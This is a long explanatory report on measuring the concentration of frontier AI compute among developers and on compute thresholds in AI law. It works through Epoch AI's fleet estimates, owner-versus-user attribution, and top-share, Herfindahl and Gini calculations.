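# Measuring how concentrated frontier AI compute is, and setting concentration thresholds for governance

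## What compute concentration is and why people track it

Compute concentration is the degree to which a small number of organisations hold, or use, most of the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence. Building the most capable models takes so much computing power that few can compete. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and funding to keep increasing the size and abilities of models. Several governments now regulate these models with laws that refer to computing power, but almost always to the amount used to build a single model. Concentration depends instead on how the total is divided among developers, and measuring that requires tools that economists first developed to study incomes and industries.

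### Chips and training runs

Compute is short for computing power, the capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Third Way, another US think tank, compares it to an abacus, where compute is roughly the number of times the beads move. The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

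Researchers track compute because they have found scaling laws in many areas of AI, where a model gets predictably better at its training task as its developer uses more compute to train it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate that compute for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in the preceding thirteen years. They also argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Chips are physical goods, so a government can count them and keep them from a particular buyer, and a data centre with tens of thousands of them is hard to hide.

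A developer uses compute for research experiments, many of which never lead to a product, and for training runs, each of which produces one model. It also uses compute for inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, and that most of its 2024 research and development compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. The training run for a well-known model may therefore be a fairly small part of the compute its developer uses in a year.

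This is one reason to distinguish the size of a training run from the size of a stock of chips. A training run is measured by its total operations, in FLOP, while a stock of chips is measured by its speed, usually in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at 8-bit arithmetic. Converting between the two measures requires knowing how long the chips run. Suppose, for illustration, that each H100e delivers 10^15 useful operations per second. Then 100,000 H100e perform 10^20 operations per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A developer with 10,000 H100e can complete the same run, but needs almost four months. Two models with the same training total can therefore come from developers whose fleets differ by a factor of ten. The developer with more chips can also do more at once. According to Epoch AI,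 a developer with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time.

The abbreviations are easy to confuse. "FLOPS" often stands for floating-point operations per second, and CSIS expands "FLOPs" in AI laws the same way, although the legal thresholds are set in total operations.

Frontier developers are organisations that build models at or near the most advanced level. Epoch AI estimates the compute of five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 range from about 0.6 million to 1.7 million H100e per developer.

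### Size, inequality and concentration

Someone who worries that "a few companies have too much compute" could be worried about size, inequality or concentration. Size is how much compute a developer has, in chips or in FLOP, regardless of how much others have. Inequality is how unevenly compute is divided among the holders in a group. Concentration is the extent to which the total is held by only a few holders, which depends on both how unequal they are and how many there are.

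The invented groups below pull these apart.

| Invented group | Total (H100e) | Largest holder's share | Inequality | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 firms with 500,000 each | 1,000,000 | 50% | none | high |
| 20 firms with 40,000 each and 80 firms with 2,500 each | 1,000,000 | 4% | high | low |
| 2 firms with 500 each | 1,000 | 50% | none | high |

Concentration is different from inequality and from the total amount of compute. If two firms each hold half of all compute, there is no inequality between them, but together they control everything. Among a hundred firms, a large one can have sixteen times as much compute as a small one without any firm coming close to dominating. Concentration is also the same whether two equal firms have 500 chips each or half a million each, although a firm with 500 chips couldn't train anything close to a frontier model in a reasonable time.

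Inequality and concentration can move in opposite directions. If the 80 small firms closed and their chips went out of use, the 20 remaining firms would all be the same size, so inequality would fall to zero. But concentration would rise, because each firm's share would grow from 4% of the original total to 5% of the remaining 800,000 H100e. A regulator who measured only inequality would record an improvement and miss the rise in concentration.

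### Where the Pareto idea comes from

Discussions of lopsided holdings soon arrive at Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who taught in Lausanne. In the 1890s he collected tax records from a number of countries and cities and looked at how many people had incomes above each level. The number fell in a regular way as the level rose:

$$N(x) = \frac{A}{x^{\alpha}}$$

Here *N(x)* is the number of people with an income above *x*, *A* is a constant that depends on the size of the population, and *α* is the Pareto exponent. Pareto found exponents of around 1.5 in the places he studied. At that value, each doubling of the income level reduces the number of people above it to about 35% of what it was. The pattern describes high incomes and fits ordinary ones badly.

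The "80/20 rule", by which a fifth of the causes produce four fifths of the effect, is a later and looser idea. Joseph Juran, an American quality-control engineer, popularised it in the mid-twentieth century after seeing that a few kinds of defect accounted for most losses in factories. He named it after Pareto but later admitted that the generalisation was his own. Pareto curves do not generally give an 80/20 split. The split is exact only when the exponent is about 1.16; at 1.5, the top fifth would have about 58% of the total.

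Both ideas seem to fit compute because a few developers have very large fleets, while many companies, universities and start-ups have small ones. Training runs look uneven too. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used a database of notable models to calculate that about 90% of the training compute in 2023 went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. But an 80/20 split describes inequality and doesn't establish how concentrated compute is. Among the hundred invented firms above, the 20 large ones fit the rule exactly, with 800,000 of the million H100e, yet no firm has more than 4%.

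### The thresholds now in law

The rules in force in late 2026 mostly rely on absolute thresholds: a fixed size, the same whatever other developers are doing.

The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of total training compute. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the law as it stood in late July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class because of its abilities or impact, and it can change the threshold through secondary legislation as algorithms and hardware improve. These duties have applied since August 2025.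 Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports the Commission's announcement that its AI Office would begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The delays that EU lawmakers agreed to this year concern other parts of the Act.

California set its threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust a finished model). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.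 All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large ones must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 is much more likely to have taken effect in January 2026 than in January 2027, the date CSIS gives. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass and lists SB 53 among the state's current laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, counts New York and Illinois as the other states with frontier AI laws. New York ended up with the same compute and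 revenue criteria as California.

In November 2026, California Governor Newsom's office released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors. These are not yet law, and none of those in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) depends on a developer's share of compute.

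A developer can tell from its own records whether it has crossed an absolute threshold, without any information about its rivals. The weakness is that the threshold stays fixed while training compute grows. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26, with more models crossing each year than the year before. The current count is also uncertain. They put the number of publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, while CSIS reports about 18 for May 2026, three of them above 10^26. Both rely on data from Epoch AI, but a cumulative count cannot shrink, so they must be counting from different lists.

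Better methods also cause problems for compute thresholds, because they let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task with under 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. They advise building regular reviews into any compute threshold. California has done so. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and may recommend changes, according to National Law Review.

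These laws' use of fixed thresholds is also in some tension with their purpose. The California Legislature wrote into SB 53 that it wanted to track the frontier while sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier". Whether a company is behind the frontier depends on how far other companies have advanced, so a fixed threshold stops identifying these companies correctly if the frontier moves too far from it.

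### Thresholds that depend on the other developers

One way around this is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028. Such a rule is relative, but it doesn't track concentration, because it works the same way whether the models near the top come from two companies or fifteen.

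A concentration threshold would depend on how much compute one developer has relative to the others, or on how the total is divided among them. If every frontier developer doubled its fleet, their training runs could pass successive absolute thresholds while each developer's share stayed the same. If one developer took over a rival's data centres, its share would jump on the day of the deal, even if no training run got larger.

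Kumar and Manning roughly gauge concentration by the largest training run's share of all the compute used to train models released in a year. If that share is 50%, at most two developers could have trained a model that large, and if it is 5%, up to twenty could have in theory. In their data, the share was 46% in 2020, the year of OpenAI's GPT-3, and 15% in 2022, when Google's Minerva was the largest. The share changed so much in two years that little can be concluded from any single year. The measure also excludes the compute developers use for research and inference.

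People want to measure concentration mainly because control over a large share of the world's compute is a form of economic and political power. Heim and colleagues warn that both companies and governments could abuse this power. A measure would also show whether the number of developers able to compete at the frontier is growing or shrinking. Regulators could use it to judge how much of frontier development they would reach by supervising only a few firms.

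Turning that wish into a workable rule takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to choose whose compute to count, since adding or dropping a single developer changes every share. The next steps are to calculate concentration and test how much the result would change if the estimates were wrong. With five developers and wide margins of error, it could change a lot. Only a figure that holds up in those tests is worth interpreting as a sign of risk. The last step is to set a trigger, which combines a threshold with the duty or power that takes effect when a developer or the whole market crosses it.

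## Choosing whose compute to count and finding the figures

The same AI chip can count towards more than one company. At the end of 2025, Amazon had about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips running at Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana, and Anthropic was probably their only or main user, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). These chips belong in Amazon's total if we count by owner and in Anthropic's if we count by user, so a list that mixes the two methods can count them twice.

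Epoch AI publishes a dataset for each rule. *AI Chip Owners* covers the large holders and credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers five frontier developers and credits each with the chips available to it, whoever owns them.

### Owner, user or controller

Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 by Epoch AI's figures.

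OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in this ranking because they rent almost all of their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025. In a ranking by compute used, OpenAI comes first with about 1.7 million H100e, narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind.

Which owner ranks first also depends on which chips are counted. Google's own chips, called TPUs, supply about three quarters of its total. Microsoft ranks first if only Nvidia chips are counted. Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft and about 9% to Google.

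Control is harder to assign because the owner and the user each have some. The user chooses what the chips run, but the owner can decline to renew the contract. The hardest case is a cloud company that sells access to a developer's models and runs them on its own chips. The developer earns money from those chips but may be unable to switch them to research. Epoch AI follows each developer's accounts in this case. Its estimate for Anthropic includes the chips because Anthropic pays for this compute and records all the revenue. Its estimate for OpenAI excludes the equivalent chips at Microsoft because OpenAI did not pay for that compute and, before 2026, recorded only 20% of the revenue.

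This choice could change the estimates by 10% to 25%, according to Epoch AI. On the central estimates, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, but adding 25% to OpenAI's figure and subtracting 10% from Anthropic's would raise the ratio to about two.

Rental deals can also move compute between developers without any chip changing owner. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mainly uses the Colossus data centres near Memphis, which belong to its parent company, SpaceX. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. This deal doesn't change a count by owner, but in a count by user Anthropic gained almost half as much compute from Colossus 1 alone as SpaceXAI had used in total at the end of 2025. Google, which also rents compute to Anthropic, has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia makes)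 from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

A regulator can use the owner count to see which companies could cut off a developer's compute, but needs the user count to see which developers could train the most capable models.

### Laboratory or parent company

The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs also use AI chips to run large models for choosing advertisements and recommending content, and Google rents chips to outside customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, of which Google DeepMind used a little under half. Counting parent companies instead of laboratories would therefore put Google far ahead of OpenAI.

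Meta's rank also depends on whether you count all the compute it owned or only what was running. It owned about 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI used, but only about 1.7 million of that was running, which puts Meta level with OpenAI.

The argument for counting the parent company's compute is that the parent can reassign its chips. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in 2025 to give Meta Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute", and he could keep that promise partly by taking chips from other divisions. California's SB 53 already counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. The argument against is that the parent's total includes compute that others are using. If Google's total covers its whole fleet, it includes chips that Anthropic rents, and those chips are then counted for both companies.

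### Frontier developers or the whole world

A share also depends on the total used to calculate it. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Its *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery, although buyers may need weeks or months to install them. It also covers only the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not subtract retired chips.

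Epoch AI estimates operational compute by taking the sales total from an earlier date, to allow for the lag between sale and installation. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. The evidence for the length of the lag is thin. In May 2025 CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months, and by late that year it reported installation "within weeks". Overheating equipment reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips in early 2025.

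Epoch AI's central estimates for the five frontier developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. The 51% figure is probably too high, because the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta start from chips sold, so a longer lag would reduce them too. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

The leader's share depends heavily on which total is used. OpenAI had 28% of the compute used by the five, but only 11% to 15% of the world's operational compute. Dividing OpenAI's running chips by the 20 million sold would give 9%, which is misleading because the 20 million include chips not yet in use.

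The right total depends on the purpose. The world total includes companies that build smaller models, image and video generators, biology software and the systems that rank posts on social media. A regulator concerned with the most capable models has little reason to count all of these. But a total for frontier developers requires someone to decide which companies to include. Epoch AI does not know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon use for their own models, and says the amounts could be large.

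### Stock, new purchases or training runs

A developer's stock is the compute it has on one date. New purchases show where the market is going and can quickly change how developers rank. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. At such rates, the last two years of shipments make up most of the total stock, so a company that buys heavily for two years can go from almost nothing to a large share.

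Ranking developers by their training runs gives a different order. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known runs at the time, on 16,000 H100 chips. By the end of that year it owned about 830,000 H100e. Measuring training runs is useful for a law that regulates individual models, but it misses most of what a developer's chips do.

### How Epoch AI estimates each developer's compute

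Developers rarely publish how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from electrical power, spending and ownership. It builds a Monte Carlo model for each developer by giving every uncertain input a range, drawing many random combinations and calculating the result for each. The central estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

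OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI adjusts the 2025 figure for rounding, possible error and a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other overheads as well as computing equipment. The adjusted median is 1.95 gigawatts.

Epoch AI then converts OpenAI's power into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling about a quarter earlier. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090 watts, but a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s and 1,210 if they are GB200s, so the estimate depends heavily on the mix. Applying the full mix to OpenAI's power gives 1.74 million H100e.

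OpenAI's spending on cloud compute, reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a check on the estimate from power. Epoch AI estimates the spending rate at the end of the year and divides it by typical rental prices, which gives 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with about 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025. taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, quotes OpenAI describing Anthropic as "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve". OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that about half of this power went to Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing per watt than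 the rest of Anthropic's fleet. At the blended rate of 865 H100e per megawatt, the median of 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

Anthropic's reported spending is harder to reconcile with the memo's power figures. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but the memo gave it 74% as much power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Amazon's data centres offer some independent support for the memo's figure, since Project Rainier in Indiana and a second site in Mississippi probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting the chips Anthropic rented elsewhere. There is no power figure for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI divides an estimated spending rate of $3.58 billion a year by a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour to get 209,000 H100e.

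Google DeepMind's estimate starts with Google's whole fleet and then takes a share of it:

$$4.98\text{ million} \times 0.69 \times (0.50 \times 0.35 + 0.50 \times 0.57) \approx 1.58\text{ million H100e}$$

The first number is what Google owned, and 0.69 is the fraction Epoch AI thinks was running. The bracket splits that compute in half because Alphabet, Google's parent, said that about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. The other two numbers are largely guesses about Google DeepMind's share of each half. Epoch AI's ranges are 20% to 60% for the cloud half and 40% to 80% for the internal half. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to training at Google DeepMind, which at least makes a large share plausible.

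Epoch AI treats Meta the same way. About 74% of Meta's 2.3 million H100e was running, and Epoch AI attributes about half of that to Meta Superintelligence Labs, plus about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity. The true share could be anywhere from 33% to 80%, though Epoch AI calls this range rough. Industry commentators put the share going to recommendation systems at 50% to 60% in mid-2025, early in Meta's push into frontier AI.

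The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most reliable, because SpaceX has disclosed which chips are in its data centres. Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2 held about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adds a small allowance for other sites and rented chips.

### The estimates for 2024 and 2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI published its central estimates for the end of 2025. Its documentation gives the 2024 intervals. All figures below are in thousands of H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

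| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 615 (551–700) |

OpenAI's disclosures also allow an estimate of 103,000 H100e for the end of 2023. SpaceXAI's 2025 median is now 635,000 in the documentation, slightly higher than in the table.

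The order at the top is uncertain. OpenAI's median estimate is 10% above Google DeepMind's, but the intervals overlap almost completely. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had the higher median. Epoch AI is more confident about the bottom of the table, where SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

The five medians add up to about 1.5 million H100e in 2024 and 6.1 million in 2025, so the group's compute roughly quadrupled. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled over the same year, which means the group's share of it grew. Anthropic grew fastest, by a factor of almost six.

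Figures covering all five developers on the same basis stop at the end of 2025, and the market has changed a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic may therefore be much closer to OpenAI now than the table shows.

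### What the figures leave out

The largest gap is China. Epoch AI says its user estimates cover only US developers because its research hasn't yet gone further. Its ownership data treat all Chinese customers as one group, so they can't show whether one Chinese company holds most of the chips or many companies hold a small share each. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque.

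The 5% attributed to Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, in breach of US export controls. Court documents and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, which Epoch AI says is about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself. That ratio implies that China lawfully holds about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the median smuggling estimate gives roughly 1.9 million, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide.

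Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar figure using a separate method. Its October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate counts chips by location instead of owner, so its match with the 9% figure is only loose support. Still, China's share could easily be twice the official-channel figure.

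Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and those chips are counted as the cloud company's in ownership data. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents compute from Oracle, but that compute counts as Oracle's.

Data on training compute have also become scarcer. Epoch AI notes that they have been limited since early 2025 for leading closed models, whose developers keep the trained model private. Outsiders have to estimate the figures, and Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for its models have typically been too high.

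Even a perfect count of H100e would miss differences in fleets' memory, the connections between their chips and the time the chips sit idle. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times. Two developers with equal H100e could therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

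### What governments can require companies to report

The United States briefly had a reporting duty that would have filled some of these gaps. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, or about 50,000 H100e at their rated 8-bit speed. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The cluster reports would mainly have identified owners, so a regulator would still have needed the rental contracts to work out who was using the chips.

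The EU's AI Act already requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document the computing resources used to train it, including the number of operations and the training time, and to give this to the Commission's AI Office on request. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules also cover Chinese and US developers that offer models in the EU, so the AI Office can obtain training figures that no outside researcher has. But the documentation isn't public, and because the duties concern individual models, developers don't have to report how many chips they use in total.

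US state laws provide less. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but not a compute figure.

At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so it is unclear whether developers also report their compute to the government.

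Export controls may reveal more about offshore rental. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a know-your-customer scheme, in which cloud companies check who is renting their chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Applicants will presumably have to tell officials about those customers, which would provide some of the information a know-your-customer scheme would.

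So far, general business law has led companies to reveal more about their fleet sizes than AI law has. SpaceX stated in the prospectus for its public share offering that its two Colossus sites have a combined power of about 1.0 gigawatt. US competition law can also reach private companies. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their cloud partnerships. The commission could use the same power to ask every large developer how many chips it uses, who owns them and when the contracts end.

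## Calculating the top share, the Herfindahl index and the Gini coefficient

Epoch AI's median estimates of the five frontier developers' compute at the end of 2025 add up to 6,127,000 H100e. Dividing each developer's compute by that total gives its share, and every concentration index is calculated from these shares. Epoch AI does not report the shares and index values below, which are calculated from its medians. The calculations assume the medians are exact, although their margins of error are wide.

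| Developer | Compute (thousand H100e) | Share (%) | Running total (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 25.8 | 54.3 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 19.4 | 73.7 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 16.3 | 90.0 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 101 |
| Total | 6,127 | 100.0 | | 2,219 |

The squares come from unrounded shares. Squaring the rounded percentages gives a total of 2,214 instead.

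### Top shares

The top share is the fraction held by the largest holder, or by the largest *k* holders together:

$$C_k = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k$$

Here *s₁* is the largest share, *s₂* the second largest, and so on. OpenAI has the largest share, at 28.4%, and adding Google DeepMind's gives a top-two share of 54.3%. Competition economists usually report the top-four share, but it is not very informative for a group of five, because it would be 80% even if all five developers had equal shares.

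A top share is easy to explain, and calculating it takes only the leaders' figures and the total. But it doesn't show how the remaining compute is divided among the holders below the cut-off. The top-two share would still be 54.3% if a hundred small companies held the rest.

We can also fix a share of the total and count the fewest developers that together exceed it. For a share of one half, the count is two. Economists call this kind of figure an occupancy count, and blockchain researchers call the version for one half the "Nakamoto coefficient".

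The 50% threshold matters for a blockchain because a group with most of the voting power can block or reverse transactions. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied a blockchain network that pays people to run and score AI models. The network has 64 sub-networks, where an account's voting power depends on how many tokens it has staked, or locked up. In more than half of the sub-networks, fewer than 1% of accounts together held 51% of the staked tokens. Two AI developers gain no comparable power when their combined share of compute passes 50%, so the threshold is only a convention for compute. The number of developers needed to pass 50% is also a coarse measure, because it is two whether the top two have 26% each or 49% each.

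### The Herfindahl index

The Herfindahl index, or HHI, uses every holder's share. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

The index's full name, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, comes from two economists. Orris Herfindahl used the sum of squares to study the steel industry, while Albert Hirschman took the square root of that sum, according to Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020). Herfindahl's version is now standard.

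The HHI for the five developers is 2,219, on a scale where a single holder would score 10,000. The index squares each developer's share, which gives the largest holders extra weight. OpenAI has 28% of the compute but contributes 36% of the index, while SpaceXAI has 10% and contributes under 5%.

If you pick two units of compute at random from the whole pool, the chance that the same developer uses both is the HHI divided by 10,000, or about 22% here.

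The effective number turns the index into a count of equal holders:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10{,}000}{\text{HHI}} = \frac{10{,}000}{2{,}219} \approx 4.5$$

Five equal developers would have an HHI of 2,000 and four would have 2,500. The actual HHI is about halfway between, so compute is divided almost as evenly among the five developers as it could be.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

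The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and it comes from a graph called the Lorenz curve. To draw the curve, rank the holders from smallest to largest, then plot the percentage of holders counted so far against their combined share of the total. For the five developers:

| Developers counted, smallest first | Combined share of compute (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (20%) | 10.0 |
| 2 of 5 (40%) | 26.3 |
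| 3 of 5 (60%) | 45.7 |
| 4 of 5 (80%) | 71.6 |
| 5 of 5 (100%) | 100.0 |

If all five had the same amount, the curve would be a straight diagonal, with 20% of the developers having 20% of the compute, and so on. Inequality makes the curve sag below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. With straight lines between the points, this becomes:

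$$G = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\left(L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *Lᵢ* is the combined share of the *i* smallest holders, written as a fraction. For the five developers:

$$G = 1 - \frac{2}{5}\,(0.100 + 0.263 + 0.457 + 0.716 + 0.5) \approx 0.19$$

A Gini coefficient of zero means that all holders have equal shares. For *n* holders, the upper limit is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.8 for five holders, and the Gini approaches it when one holder has almost everything. A monopoly also gives zero, because there are no other holders to compare it with. Du Pisanie (2013) points out in *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm* that some economics textbooks wrongly give monopoly as the case where the Gini is highest.

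### Why the HHI looks high and the Gini looks low

An HHI of 2,219 is high by the standards of competition law, since the 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". But a Gini of 0.19 would be remarkably low for incomes in any country. Both figures are correct, and a short derivation shows why one looks high and the other low.

Let *xᵢ* be the compute of developer *i*, *μ* the mean and *σ* the standard deviation, dividing by *n*. The total is *nμ*, so in terms of compute the HHI is:

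$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\sum x_i^2}{(n\mu)^2}$$

By the definition of the standard deviation, the sum of the squares equals *n*(*σ*² + *μ*²). Substituting this and cancelling leaves:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{1 + CV^2}{n}$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is *σ*/*μ*. Nutter, in *Industrial Concentration*, gives the same result in words. For the five developers, the mean is about 1,225,000 H100e and the standard deviation about 406,000, so the CV is 0.33 and its square is 0.11. The formula then gives 10,000 × 1.11/5, or about 2,219 before rounding.

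The formula separates the effect of having few developers from the effect of inequality between them. Five equal developers would have an HHI of 2,000, which already exceeds the 1,800 threshold, and the inequality between these five adds only 219 points. Because they are fairly similar in size, the Gini looks low even though the HHI looks high.

The Gini doesn't depend on the number of holders in this way. If each of the five developers were matched by another with the same amount of compute, the Lorenz curve would keep its shape and the Gini would stay at 0.19, but every share would halve, so the HHI would fall to about 1,110.

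The difference can be extreme. Du Pisanie calculated the Gini for three invented markets in which every firm except the leader has a 5% share. This table adds HHIs calculated from the same shares.

| Market | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 firms: one with 95%, one with 5% | 0.45 | 9,050 |
| 5 firms: one with 80%, four with 5% | 0.60 | 6,500 |
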